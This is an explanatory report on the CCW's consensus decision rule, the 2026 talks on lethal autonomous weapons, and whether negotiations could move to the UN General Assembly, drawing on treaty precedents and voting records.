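# The CCW consensus rule and the proposal to negotiate an autonomous weapons treaty elsewhere

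## How does the CCW make decisions, and what is the case against its consensus rule?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer robots". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, reports in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies have begun to use them, for example in Ukraine. Critics doubt that a machine has the judgement that the laws of war require, ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and argue that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions is an affront to human dignity. Russia, India and the United States have replied that such weapons can reduce civilian casualties, and Russia has added that a machine cannot panic.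 *An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes both positions.

Since 2014, states have debated autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties, including Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and every member of the European Union. Since 2017, a working group open to all parties, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), has handled the subject. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference closed in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia objected, and that the talks will continue until 2028. Many campaigners and some governments blame the consensus rule and want to move negotiations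 to the UN General Assembly or to a process that willing states would set up themselves.

### A framework with optional protocols

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it came into force in 1983. The Convention itself is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols. *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition of the treaty, contains the full text of all five. The three original protocols cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. In 1995 the parties added a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in 1996 they tightened the landmine rules. They adopted the fifth protocol, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, in November 2003 and have added none since.

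A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. In a war, the states that have accepted it stay bound towards one another even if another belligerent has not. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would therefore bind Russia or the United States only if that state accepted it.

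### Where the consensus requirement comes from

Consensus in disarmament talks means that no state formally objects, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both officials of the UN's disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state may dislike parts of a text, record its reservations and still let the text through.

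Article 8 of the Convention sets out how to amend it and add new protocols, but does not contain the word "consensus" or "vote". Any party may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then asks all the parties for their views, and must convene a conference if a majority of them (and no fewer than eighteen) agree. That conference is open to every state, including those outside the CCW, and may agree on new protocols, "adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The same formula applies when a Review Conference takes up a protocol.

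The rules of procedure do not settle the question either, because Rule 34 in the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), on decision-making, only refers back to Article 8. The conference adopted these rules with some oral amendments. According to the CCW Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006), its president, the French ambassador François Rivasseau, affirmed in a statement on Rule 34 that the parties had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a decision by vote. The earlier record supports this for the main texts of the 1990s. The CCW Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) lists both the blinding-laser protocol and the revised landmine protocol as adopted by consensus. Far fewer states had to agree then, and only 44 parties attended the session that adopted the laser protocol.

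The CCW's consensus requirement comes from practice and from a statement that recorded that practice. The treaty itself does not explicitly require consensus.

The parties could probably vote lawfully, though there is an argument against it. Article 8 lets a majority convene a conference, and nothing in it forbids that conference from voting. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the general code for making and interpreting treaties, also provides a default rule that an international conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. An objector would point to the words "in the same manner as this Convention". If the negotiators of 1980 worked by consensus, as Rivasseau's statement implies, those words can be read as requiring the same method. The Vienna Convention also allows the parties' later practice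 to count as evidence of what a treaty means, and the CCW's parties have long made decisions by consensus.

The practical obstacle is bigger than the legal one. Under the 2006 draft, changing or suspending the rules of procedure takes a decision of the conference, and by practice that decision also needs consensus. Governments can obstruct even the existing rules. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm them only if the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the annual meeting had to go ahead informally. Two smaller CCW meetings in November 2026 ended without even an agenda because of a similar demand. A government can use the same tactic to hold up new rules that would let others outvote it.

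Article 8 offers a way around the consensus rule, at least for convening a negotiating conference, which needs the support of only a majority, or 65 parties. Stop Killer Robots proposed in August 2026 that a state or group of states write to the Secretary-General to request a conference if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate. By the coalition's own count, 66 parties had by then said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. That margin is thin, because expressing readiness in a working group is easier for a government than signing up to a conference that Washington and Moscow oppose. The new conference would also have to settle how it takes decisions, which would reopen the argument over "in the same manner".

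### The critics' argument

The case for leaving the CCW runs roughly as follows.

1. Most states want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty, and the tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* refers to the midpoint of the November 2026 conference alone.
2. One objection stops a mandate. Without consensus the parties cannot open negotiations, and in July 2022 they could not even settle whether the GGE should meet for ten days or twenty the following year.
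3. The states that object are those developing the weapons. Human Rights Watch named Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents of a binding protocol at the 2021 Review Conference.
4. The CCW therefore cannot deliver a treaty, and states that want one must negotiate it in another forum.

There is clearly a general majority, but a much narrower one, 66 of 128 parties, supported negotiating from the GGE's particular text in August 2026. The claim about who objects fits the best-known cases, but the argument does not depend on it, because the rule lets any party block a decision. In 2021, for example, Russia and Cuba blocked informal consultations on incendiary weapons that Ireland had proposed. The conclusion is more open to dispute. The claim that the CCW "cannot" deliver is a forecast from its record, and the advice to go elsewhere also assumes that a treaty negotiated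 without the objectors would be worth having.

The critics' case is stronger because protocols are optional. A state can already avoid new rules by declining to accept a protocol, but blocking a mandate also prevents other states from using the CCW to bind themselves. However, Human Rights Watch, one of the critics, argues that treaties of this kind shape the conduct even of states that never join. If that is right, a military power has reason to fear a protocol it does not intend to accept, and its objection is more justified than it first appears.

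The argument is older than the 2026 conference. Human Rights Watch (2021) recommended a standalone process or one under the General Assembly in December 2021, just after the previous Review Conference had settled for a mandate to "consider proposals". In November 2022, *An Agenda for Action* made the case at length. It found four faults in the CCW: the parties share no common purpose, they decide by consensus, they set themselves no deadlines, and some of them try to shut out civil society. It proposed that states already wanting a treaty commit themselves to that aim at the outset, fix a date for finishing, admit campaigners and international organisations, and decide both procedure and substance by majority vote. Its models were the landmine and cluster munition treaties and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Consensus is one of the four faults, but it makes the others harder to fix,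 because setting a deadline or guaranteeing observers a seat would also need every party's assent. Also in November 2022, Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, complained of "a one-state forum", meaning Russia.

Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office wrote in 2026 that consensus in the CCW has moved "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026). On this view, the rule gives states an incentive to withhold agreement as leverage, whatever the subject under discussion. Russia's demands about observers illustrate this, since they arose from a quarrel with the European Union over Ukraine and had little to do with autonomous weapons. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), the report in the newsletter *Spoiler Alert* that quotes Issar, also carries a call from Grete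 Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, for Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW.

Governments that sympathise have mostly been more cautious. Ireland objected in 2021 that consensus was handing "the power of veto to a small number of states". That year, Switzerland and fifteen others asked only that states invoke the practice "responsibly and seldom", which would leave the rule unchanged. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama were still working within the CCW. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their proposal for twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol.

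Stop Killer Robots took a similar position for most of 2026. It wanted a CCW mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, and held that the choice of forum mattered less than making a start. But it said that a mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, or left the outcome open, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The mandate of 21 November, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", does not meet that standard because it leaves the instrument's legal status unsettled. The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, responded the same day that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). She did not name another forum there, but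 the coalition had already urged in August that willing states go ahead if others refused to join.

### The defence of consensus

The principled defence of consensus is that arms treaties directly affect national security, and governments are reluctant to let a majority of other governments decide what they may do to defend themselves. Ebo and Prizeman report that many states regard consensus as essential to credible outcomes that states can carry out. They credit the rule with drawing a wide range of countries into the CCW, including militarily significant ones, but concede that it has made progress on substance difficult. The Convention's preamble likewise calls it desirable that all states join, "especially the militarily significant States". On this view, a rule on autonomous weapons written without any of the main producers would govern the armies least likely to deploy them.

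Governments have defended the principle most openly in nuclear diplomacy. In 1996, when supporters of the nuclear test-ban treaty took the text from the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament to the General Assembly, Russia went along but insisted that the step must set no precedent. In 2015, the United States declined to support the final document of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and defended "the principles of consensus and equality" for planned talks on the Middle East. France said the 2017 nuclear ban, which its supporters had adopted by vote, tended to "undermine the very foundations of multilateralism", by which it meant dialogue aimed at consensus. The argument applies only in part to autonomous weapons. A few identifiable states hold all nuclear weapons, so a disarmament agreement without them would not eliminate any. Many more countries could build or buy autonomous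 weapons, and a treaty among those countries would restrain some potential users even if the largest armies stayed out.

Human Rights Watch disputes the claim that consensus protects all states equally. It argues that a powerful state can block a proposal without much hesitation, while a small one risks alienating an ally it depends on, so it gives way or is ignored. This is only a tendency, as Cuba's objection in 2021 shows. Critics also reply that keeping the military powers in the talks has achieved little, because those powers use their presence to limit the text to what they would have done anyway. States may well comply with such a rule, but doing so wouldn't change their behaviour.

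The critics also argue that states can still reach consensus when voting is allowed. The landmine and cluster munition negotiators could have used a two-thirds vote but never needed to, and Human Rights Watch thinks the prospect of a vote kept delegations flexible. Ebo and Prizeman provide two examples that support this view. Parties to the nuclear ban treaty may vote at their meetings, but they made every decision at the first three by consensus. States in the UN's programme against illicit small arms went years without using its voting rule, voted on two disputed paragraphs about ammunition in 2018, and then returned to consensus.

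The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a harder case for them. Its review conferences may adopt a text by a two-thirds majority if efforts to reach consensus fail. They have never done so, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without a substantive result, because most governments believed that a document adopted over the objections of nuclear powers would carry little political weight. A right to vote would not by itself have rescued a CCW mandate if enough supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had believed the same about a mandate adopted over the objections of Russia and the United States.

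## Did the consensus rule stop a treaty on autonomous weapons?

In November 2026, the consensus rule kept the CCW from opening negotiations on a protocol that a large majority of states wanted, probably enough to win a two-thirds vote. The rule explains less about earlier years, when fewer governments had said they were ready to negotiate. It also doesn't explain why Russia and the United States oppose binding rules.

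### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and held three between 2014 and 2016. The 2016 Review Conference then set up the GGE, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019, the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Even general language was contentious then. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a campaign group's account of one GGE session, describes Russia and the United States objecting to references to human control.

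Supporters of a treaty sought a negotiating mandate at the 2021 Review Conference but did not get one. The parties instead told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they gave it a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

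The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who introduced a "rolling text" of possible elements in 2024. The number of governments willing to negotiate from that text then grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, counts 46 such states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined during the March 2026 session, many of them through a statement by the African Group, and four more joined in September. Of these 76 states, 70 were parties to the CCW.

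Before 2026, only about a third of the parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the text. The consensus rule was therefore not the only obstacle to a mandate in those years, though governments have little reason to commit to talks they expect another state to block. They also had few chances to argue for negotiations. When 44 states put their case to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, delegations skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

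### The September 2026 elements

The GGE's last two sessions showed how much states could cut from a text to reach consensus. In March, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". That month, In den Bosch said that the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding treaty in 2026 would realistically be missed, and that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree (Al-Monitor 2026).

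The group adopted its set of elements on the night of 4 September. For the first time, the parties agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. It is close to the usual definition but leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. The elements also call for human judgement and control, suitable limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and ways to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

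The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows most clearly what the group left out. Ireland listed several losses from the chair's June draft: the need for predictable, reliable and traceable systems, the role of ethics, and new legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil said the group had weakened the prohibitions and dropped one that Brazil regards as existing law, on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. These omissions matter because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack can hardly judge whether using it is lawful.

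Delegations gave different reasons for the cuts. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said the group had run out of time on some topics, including reviews of modified weapons. Even Norway, which wanted more, said several measures were not mature enough. Lack of time may well explain why the newer and more technical proposals were dropped. It explains less well why the text lost reliability, predictability and traceability, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had stated that nothing was agreed until everything was, so any party could reopen a familiar paragraph in the final week.

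Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". The count of 76 states refers to versions written before these cuts, so it could overstate support for the adopted text. But Brazil, Cuba, Mexico and Norway told the preparatory meeting that the weaker version was still a good enough basis for negotiations.

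### The proposals for a new mandate

The elements were only a list of possible contents, and the GGE's mandate did not extend beyond them, so the Review Conference had to decide what the group should do next. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions". Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol. It suggested cutting the GGE's meetings to at most five days if the group's mandate stayed much the same. It also suggested exploring the use of Article 8 to call a conference.

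The United States argued in a paper of 4 November for a non-binding document, which states could apply at once and revise as technology changed, and said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven-state group that included Austria and Brazil wanted to finish a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate that allowed two years. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference papers and the adopted final document, gives the terms of each proposal.

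| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's draft | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

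The adopted mandate has the deadline from Peru's draft and the number of meeting days the United States proposed. It leaves the main dispute, whether the result should be binding, for the GGE to take up again.

### The Review Conference of 16–21 November

The conference began on a Monday with a recurring dispute over observers. Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The dispute forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Much of the bargaining took place in private.

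The fullest account of that bargaining comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. In his telling, the text changed as follows:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Peru's draft, which would have told the GGE to "negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" by 2028. About a dozen states supported the seven-state group's one-year deadline.
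2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law and add rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant.
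4. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up more ground. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same without the presumption.
5. At about two in the morning, the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
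6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Other sources confirm the main points. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The adopted decision does not contain the word "negotiate". Reuters described hours of argument over a handful of words and said the talks ended after four in the morning.

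It is less certain who objected to what. Løvold gives Russia's last objections as hearsay, and the final document names no objectors. In his headline he blames Russia and the United States equally, but in his account of the last hours only Russia refuses the text. Reuters likewise says that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, while listing the United States and Israel with Russia as opponents of binding rules. The United States clearly opposed a protocol, but it is unknown whether it would have blocked the two o'clock version on its own, because Russia's refusal was enough to block it.

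The final document gives the GGE until 2028 to draw up an instrument "by consensus", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The group will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs further development. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The GGE will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10–12 November.

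### Would a vote have changed the outcome?

If all 128 parties had voted on Peru's draft under a two-thirds majority rule, 86 votes would have carried the mandate and 43 could have blocked it. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, apparently 12 more than necessary.

That figure is for all states, however, and some supporters of a treaty are not parties to the CCW and could not have voted. If 13 of the 98 were not parties, the total would fall to 85 and the mandate would fail by one vote. In September, 70 of the 76 states ready to negotiate were parties. The same proportion of 98 would be about 90, four more than needed. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and Swissinfo reported nearly 100, in an article excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).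 Both figures may come from the campaign's own count.

A real vote would probably have been easier to win. Under the usual two-thirds rule, every absence or abstention lowers the number of votes needed. The 70 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate by September could have adopted the mandate on their own unless at least 36 others voted against it. Few governments seem willing to oppose negotiations openly. Only five states, one of them outside the CCW, voted against an October resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee that urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument.

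The bigger doubt is whether supporters of a treaty would have voted for a mandate over Russian and American objections. In the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), France and 43 other states declared themselves ready to negotiate. But in September 2026, France told the preparatory meeting that it would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. South Africa also wanted a negotiating mandate, but praised the CCW for bringing together states with different security interests. If five of an estimated 90 supporters had switched sides in a full vote, the mandate would have failed.

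In November 2026, a two-thirds vote would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but it would not have produced the protocol itself. The parties would still have had to agree on prohibitions that they had just failed to retain in a non-binding text.

### Political will or procedure?

A rival explanation is that there is no treaty because the states with the most advanced military technology do not want new legal limits, and changing the voting rule would not change their minds. Russia's position in September and the American proposal to spend five years on a non-binding document support this view. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" without the states that have significant capabilities in autonomous weapons.

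The reluctance also extends beyond two or three governments. Among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March session, Automated Decision Research found 13 that supported a binding instrument, eight that did not and five with no declared position. India wanted more time for deliberation, and South Korea wanted all major states in the process. A government with such doubts can stay quiet while Russia objects, so the few states that openly block a text may not be the only ones relieved if it fails.

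Critics of the rule can accept most of this, because protocols are optional. Under a voting rule, Russia and the United States could have voted against the mandate, lost, and declined to join the resulting protocol.

The consensus rule and the opposition of some states together blocked a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Without the rule, supporters could probably have outvoted the opponents. But a vote could not have made Russia or the United States accept a protocol, so political will is the more important obstacle if the aim is to change what their armies do.

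### How much did consensus achieve?

Defenders of the CCW point out that the parties reached agreement twice in 2026. In den Bosch called the September elements "a monumental result". The United States said a common description of these weapons had "long eluded" the group, and Russia welcomed the report too. The elements have a value that a majority text would lack, because two leading opponents of a treaty have accepted that humans must exercise judgement and control, and that responsibility stays with people. A Russian or American official who later denies either principle will have to explain why their government approved the text.

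The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed those principles but told the preparatory meeting that the report mostly recalled general rules of war, gave developers and users too little specific guidance, and omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons that had enjoyed broad support. States reached agreement partly by leaving out the provisions most likely to constrain any of them. The principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine had also already appeared in the 2019 guiding principles. The description of the weapons is a more substantial gain, since any future treaty will need one.

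The November mandate received similar praise. Switzerland's foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward", though Switzerland had chaired the conference and so was partly judging its own work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement". But she also said the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse".

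The GGE's mandate has progressed on paper. The parties asked the group for "possible measures" in 2021, for elements of an instrument in 2023 and for the instrument itself in 2026, and the latest mandate names a binding protocol as a possible outcome. Critics find this pace far too slow for weapons that armies are already starting to use. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC, which does not share the campaigners' hostility to the forum, also regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" negotiating mandate.

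The new mandate could still lead to a protocol, but only if Russia and the United States change their position or decide not to object. The GGE must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, including any recommendation that the instrument be binding. The parties would then have to approve a protocol at their annual meeting under the same consensus practice, and the next Review Conference is not due until 2031.

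## Could the UN General Assembly negotiate the treaty instead?

The General Assembly could open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by majority vote, and no single government could stop it. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 and voted in 2016 to start talks on a nuclear weapons ban. It has also passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but none started treaty negotiations, and in the latest two the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to make progress in Geneva.

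### How the Assembly makes a treaty

The Assembly has 193 members, each with one vote. It usually leaves the drafting of a treaty to a special conference.

1. A group of states submits a draft resolution to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. The draft convenes a conference and sets its dates, its participants and the way it will take decisions.
2. The committee votes on the draft, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later.
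3. The conference negotiates a text and adopts it under the agreed rules.
4. The treaty binds only the states that join it, as with a CCW protocol.

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, and a simple majority for everything else. Opponents could argue that an arms treaty conference is an important question, so its supporters would be wise to plan for two thirds. A simple majority is enough in the First Committee.

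Both majorities are of members "present and voting", which under the Assembly's rules of procedure excludes those that abstain. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the First Committee's autonomous weapons resolution, five voted against and nine abstained. A two-thirds majority of the 168 votes counted would have been 112, and the resolution received 163, or 97%.

A government that opposes a proposal therefore has much less power in the Assembly than in the CCW. To defeat a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority, opponents must cast more than half as many votes as its supporters.

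### The four resolutions

Austria and more than forty other states put forward the first resolution in 2023. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons and report back. The campaigners welcomed the resolution, but Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) said that it did "not go far enough to call for negotiations".

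Guterres and the president of the ICRC had already urged governments, on 5 October 2023, to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. Guterres's report followed in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.

The Assembly's second resolution, in 2024, arranged two days of informal consultations in New York to discuss that report. All UN members could attend, along with the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. The sponsors described the meeting as complementary to the GGE's work. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that a few heavily armed states still insisted on cuts to the draft.

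The consultations opened on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, sent representatives. In November, Russia complained that participants had merely repeated well-known positions before a limited number of states. The turnout was respectable for informal talks, but the participants had no power to make decisions.

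The Assembly did not repeat the exercise. Its 2025 resolution encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without saying where or how, and called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The wording on a treaty also became milder. In 2024, the Assembly noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations. United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft of the later resolution, mentions his calls to "commence" them and adds his remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction.

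The 2026 text is firmer about the next step but keeps it in Geneva. Løvold quotes its call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Three weeks later, the CCW's parties agreed only to a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, so Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had asked states, in a video message to the Review Conference, to move towards negotiating a treaty.

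| Year | Main request | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For |
| 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For |
| 2025 | CCW to complete its elements | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against |
| 2026 | CCW to "advance to negotiations" | 163–5–9 | Unclear | Against |

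It is unclear whether the full Assembly has voted on the 2026 text. In 2024 and 2025, it voted on the corresponding texts on 1 or 2 December. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Chinese state media report of 4 December, describes the adoption of a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, so the Assembly had at least begun adopting this year's security texts by then.

### Who changed sides, and why

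The large majorities show that most governments want progress on autonomous weapons, but not that most want to leave the CCW, because no resolution has proposed leaving.

India's votes illustrate the difference. It voted against the 2023 resolution, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and abstained in 2024. It voted in favour in 2025, the year the sponsors dropped the New York consultations. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), the delegation thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum, so its vote should not be counted as support for an Assembly treaty.

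The United States moved the other way, from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. In 2023 its delegate supported the first resolution but rejected any "parallel process" that would make the GGE less central, and said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument (official record, United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). The United States also voted for the 2024 text, after vigorously opposing a mandate for treaty negotiations. It voted against the 2025 text, as did Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

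The reference to future negotiations may have contributed to that change, and the Trump administration's wider hostility to UN work on AI probably did too. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the American delegate explaining a vote against a separate resolution on military AI by saying that the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Concern for the CCW can hardly explain the change, since the 2025 resolution was more deferential to the CCW than the one before it.

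Separate votes on individual paragraphs in 2025 come a little closer to measuring support for a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) reports that the full Assembly voted 138 in favour, 5 against and 14 abstaining on the call to the CCW, including the words about future negotiations. The vote on the paragraph noting Guterres's calls for a binding treaty was 140–3–14, but noting his calls commits a government to very little. Fewer states vote on paragraphs than on whole texts, so the lower totals do not mean that support fell.

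### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is the best example of the Assembly overcoming a blocked consensus. It also shows that negotiating under the Assembly does not by itself remove the consensus rule. When the Assembly decided in 2009 to hold a treaty conference, it required decisions by consensus, which was the United States' condition for taking part. The first conference failed in July 2012 after the United States asked for more time. The second failed on 28 March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text.

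The treaty's supporters then took the same text to the full Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three objectors voted against it, Russia, China and India abstained, and the United States voted in favour. The treaty came into force at the end of 2014.

Some governments still resent how this happened. Cuba told the First Committee in 2023 that states had adopted the treaty "through a premature vote when the negotiations had not yet been concluded", and that the text favours countries that export arms. Cuba has a point about the timing, because the conference had ended without agreement. However, any participant could have held out for changes during the two rounds of negotiation, and only three did so at the end.

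The comparison with autonomous weapons is limited, because in 2013 supporters had a finished treaty and the world's largest arms exporter was willing to vote for it. The GGE's elements lack the provisions on joining, entry into force and enforcement that a treaty needs, so the Assembly would have to convene a conference to turn them into one. This time, the United States and Russia are also among the objectors.

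The precedent is more useful for the end of the GGE's work. If the group produces a nearly complete protocol by 2028 and one or two parties block it, supporters could take the text to the Assembly, as happened with the arms trade treaty and, in 1996, the nuclear test ban. The present mandate would therefore have some value even to governments that expect it to fail, provided the search for consensus has not weakened the text too much.

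### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is closer to what campaigners propose, because its supporters used majority votes from the start and knew the main powers would oppose them. An Assembly working group recommended negotiations in August 2016. On 27 October, the First Committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to hold a conference the following year. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), from a physicians' group that campaigned for the treaty, describes activists dividing delegations by alphabet and region and lobbying each one before the vote.

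The full Assembly confirmed the decision in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The conference worked under the Assembly's rules of procedure, so no single state could block the treaty. It adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, less than nine months after the committee's vote. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since. By October 2025, 95 states had signed and 74 were parties.

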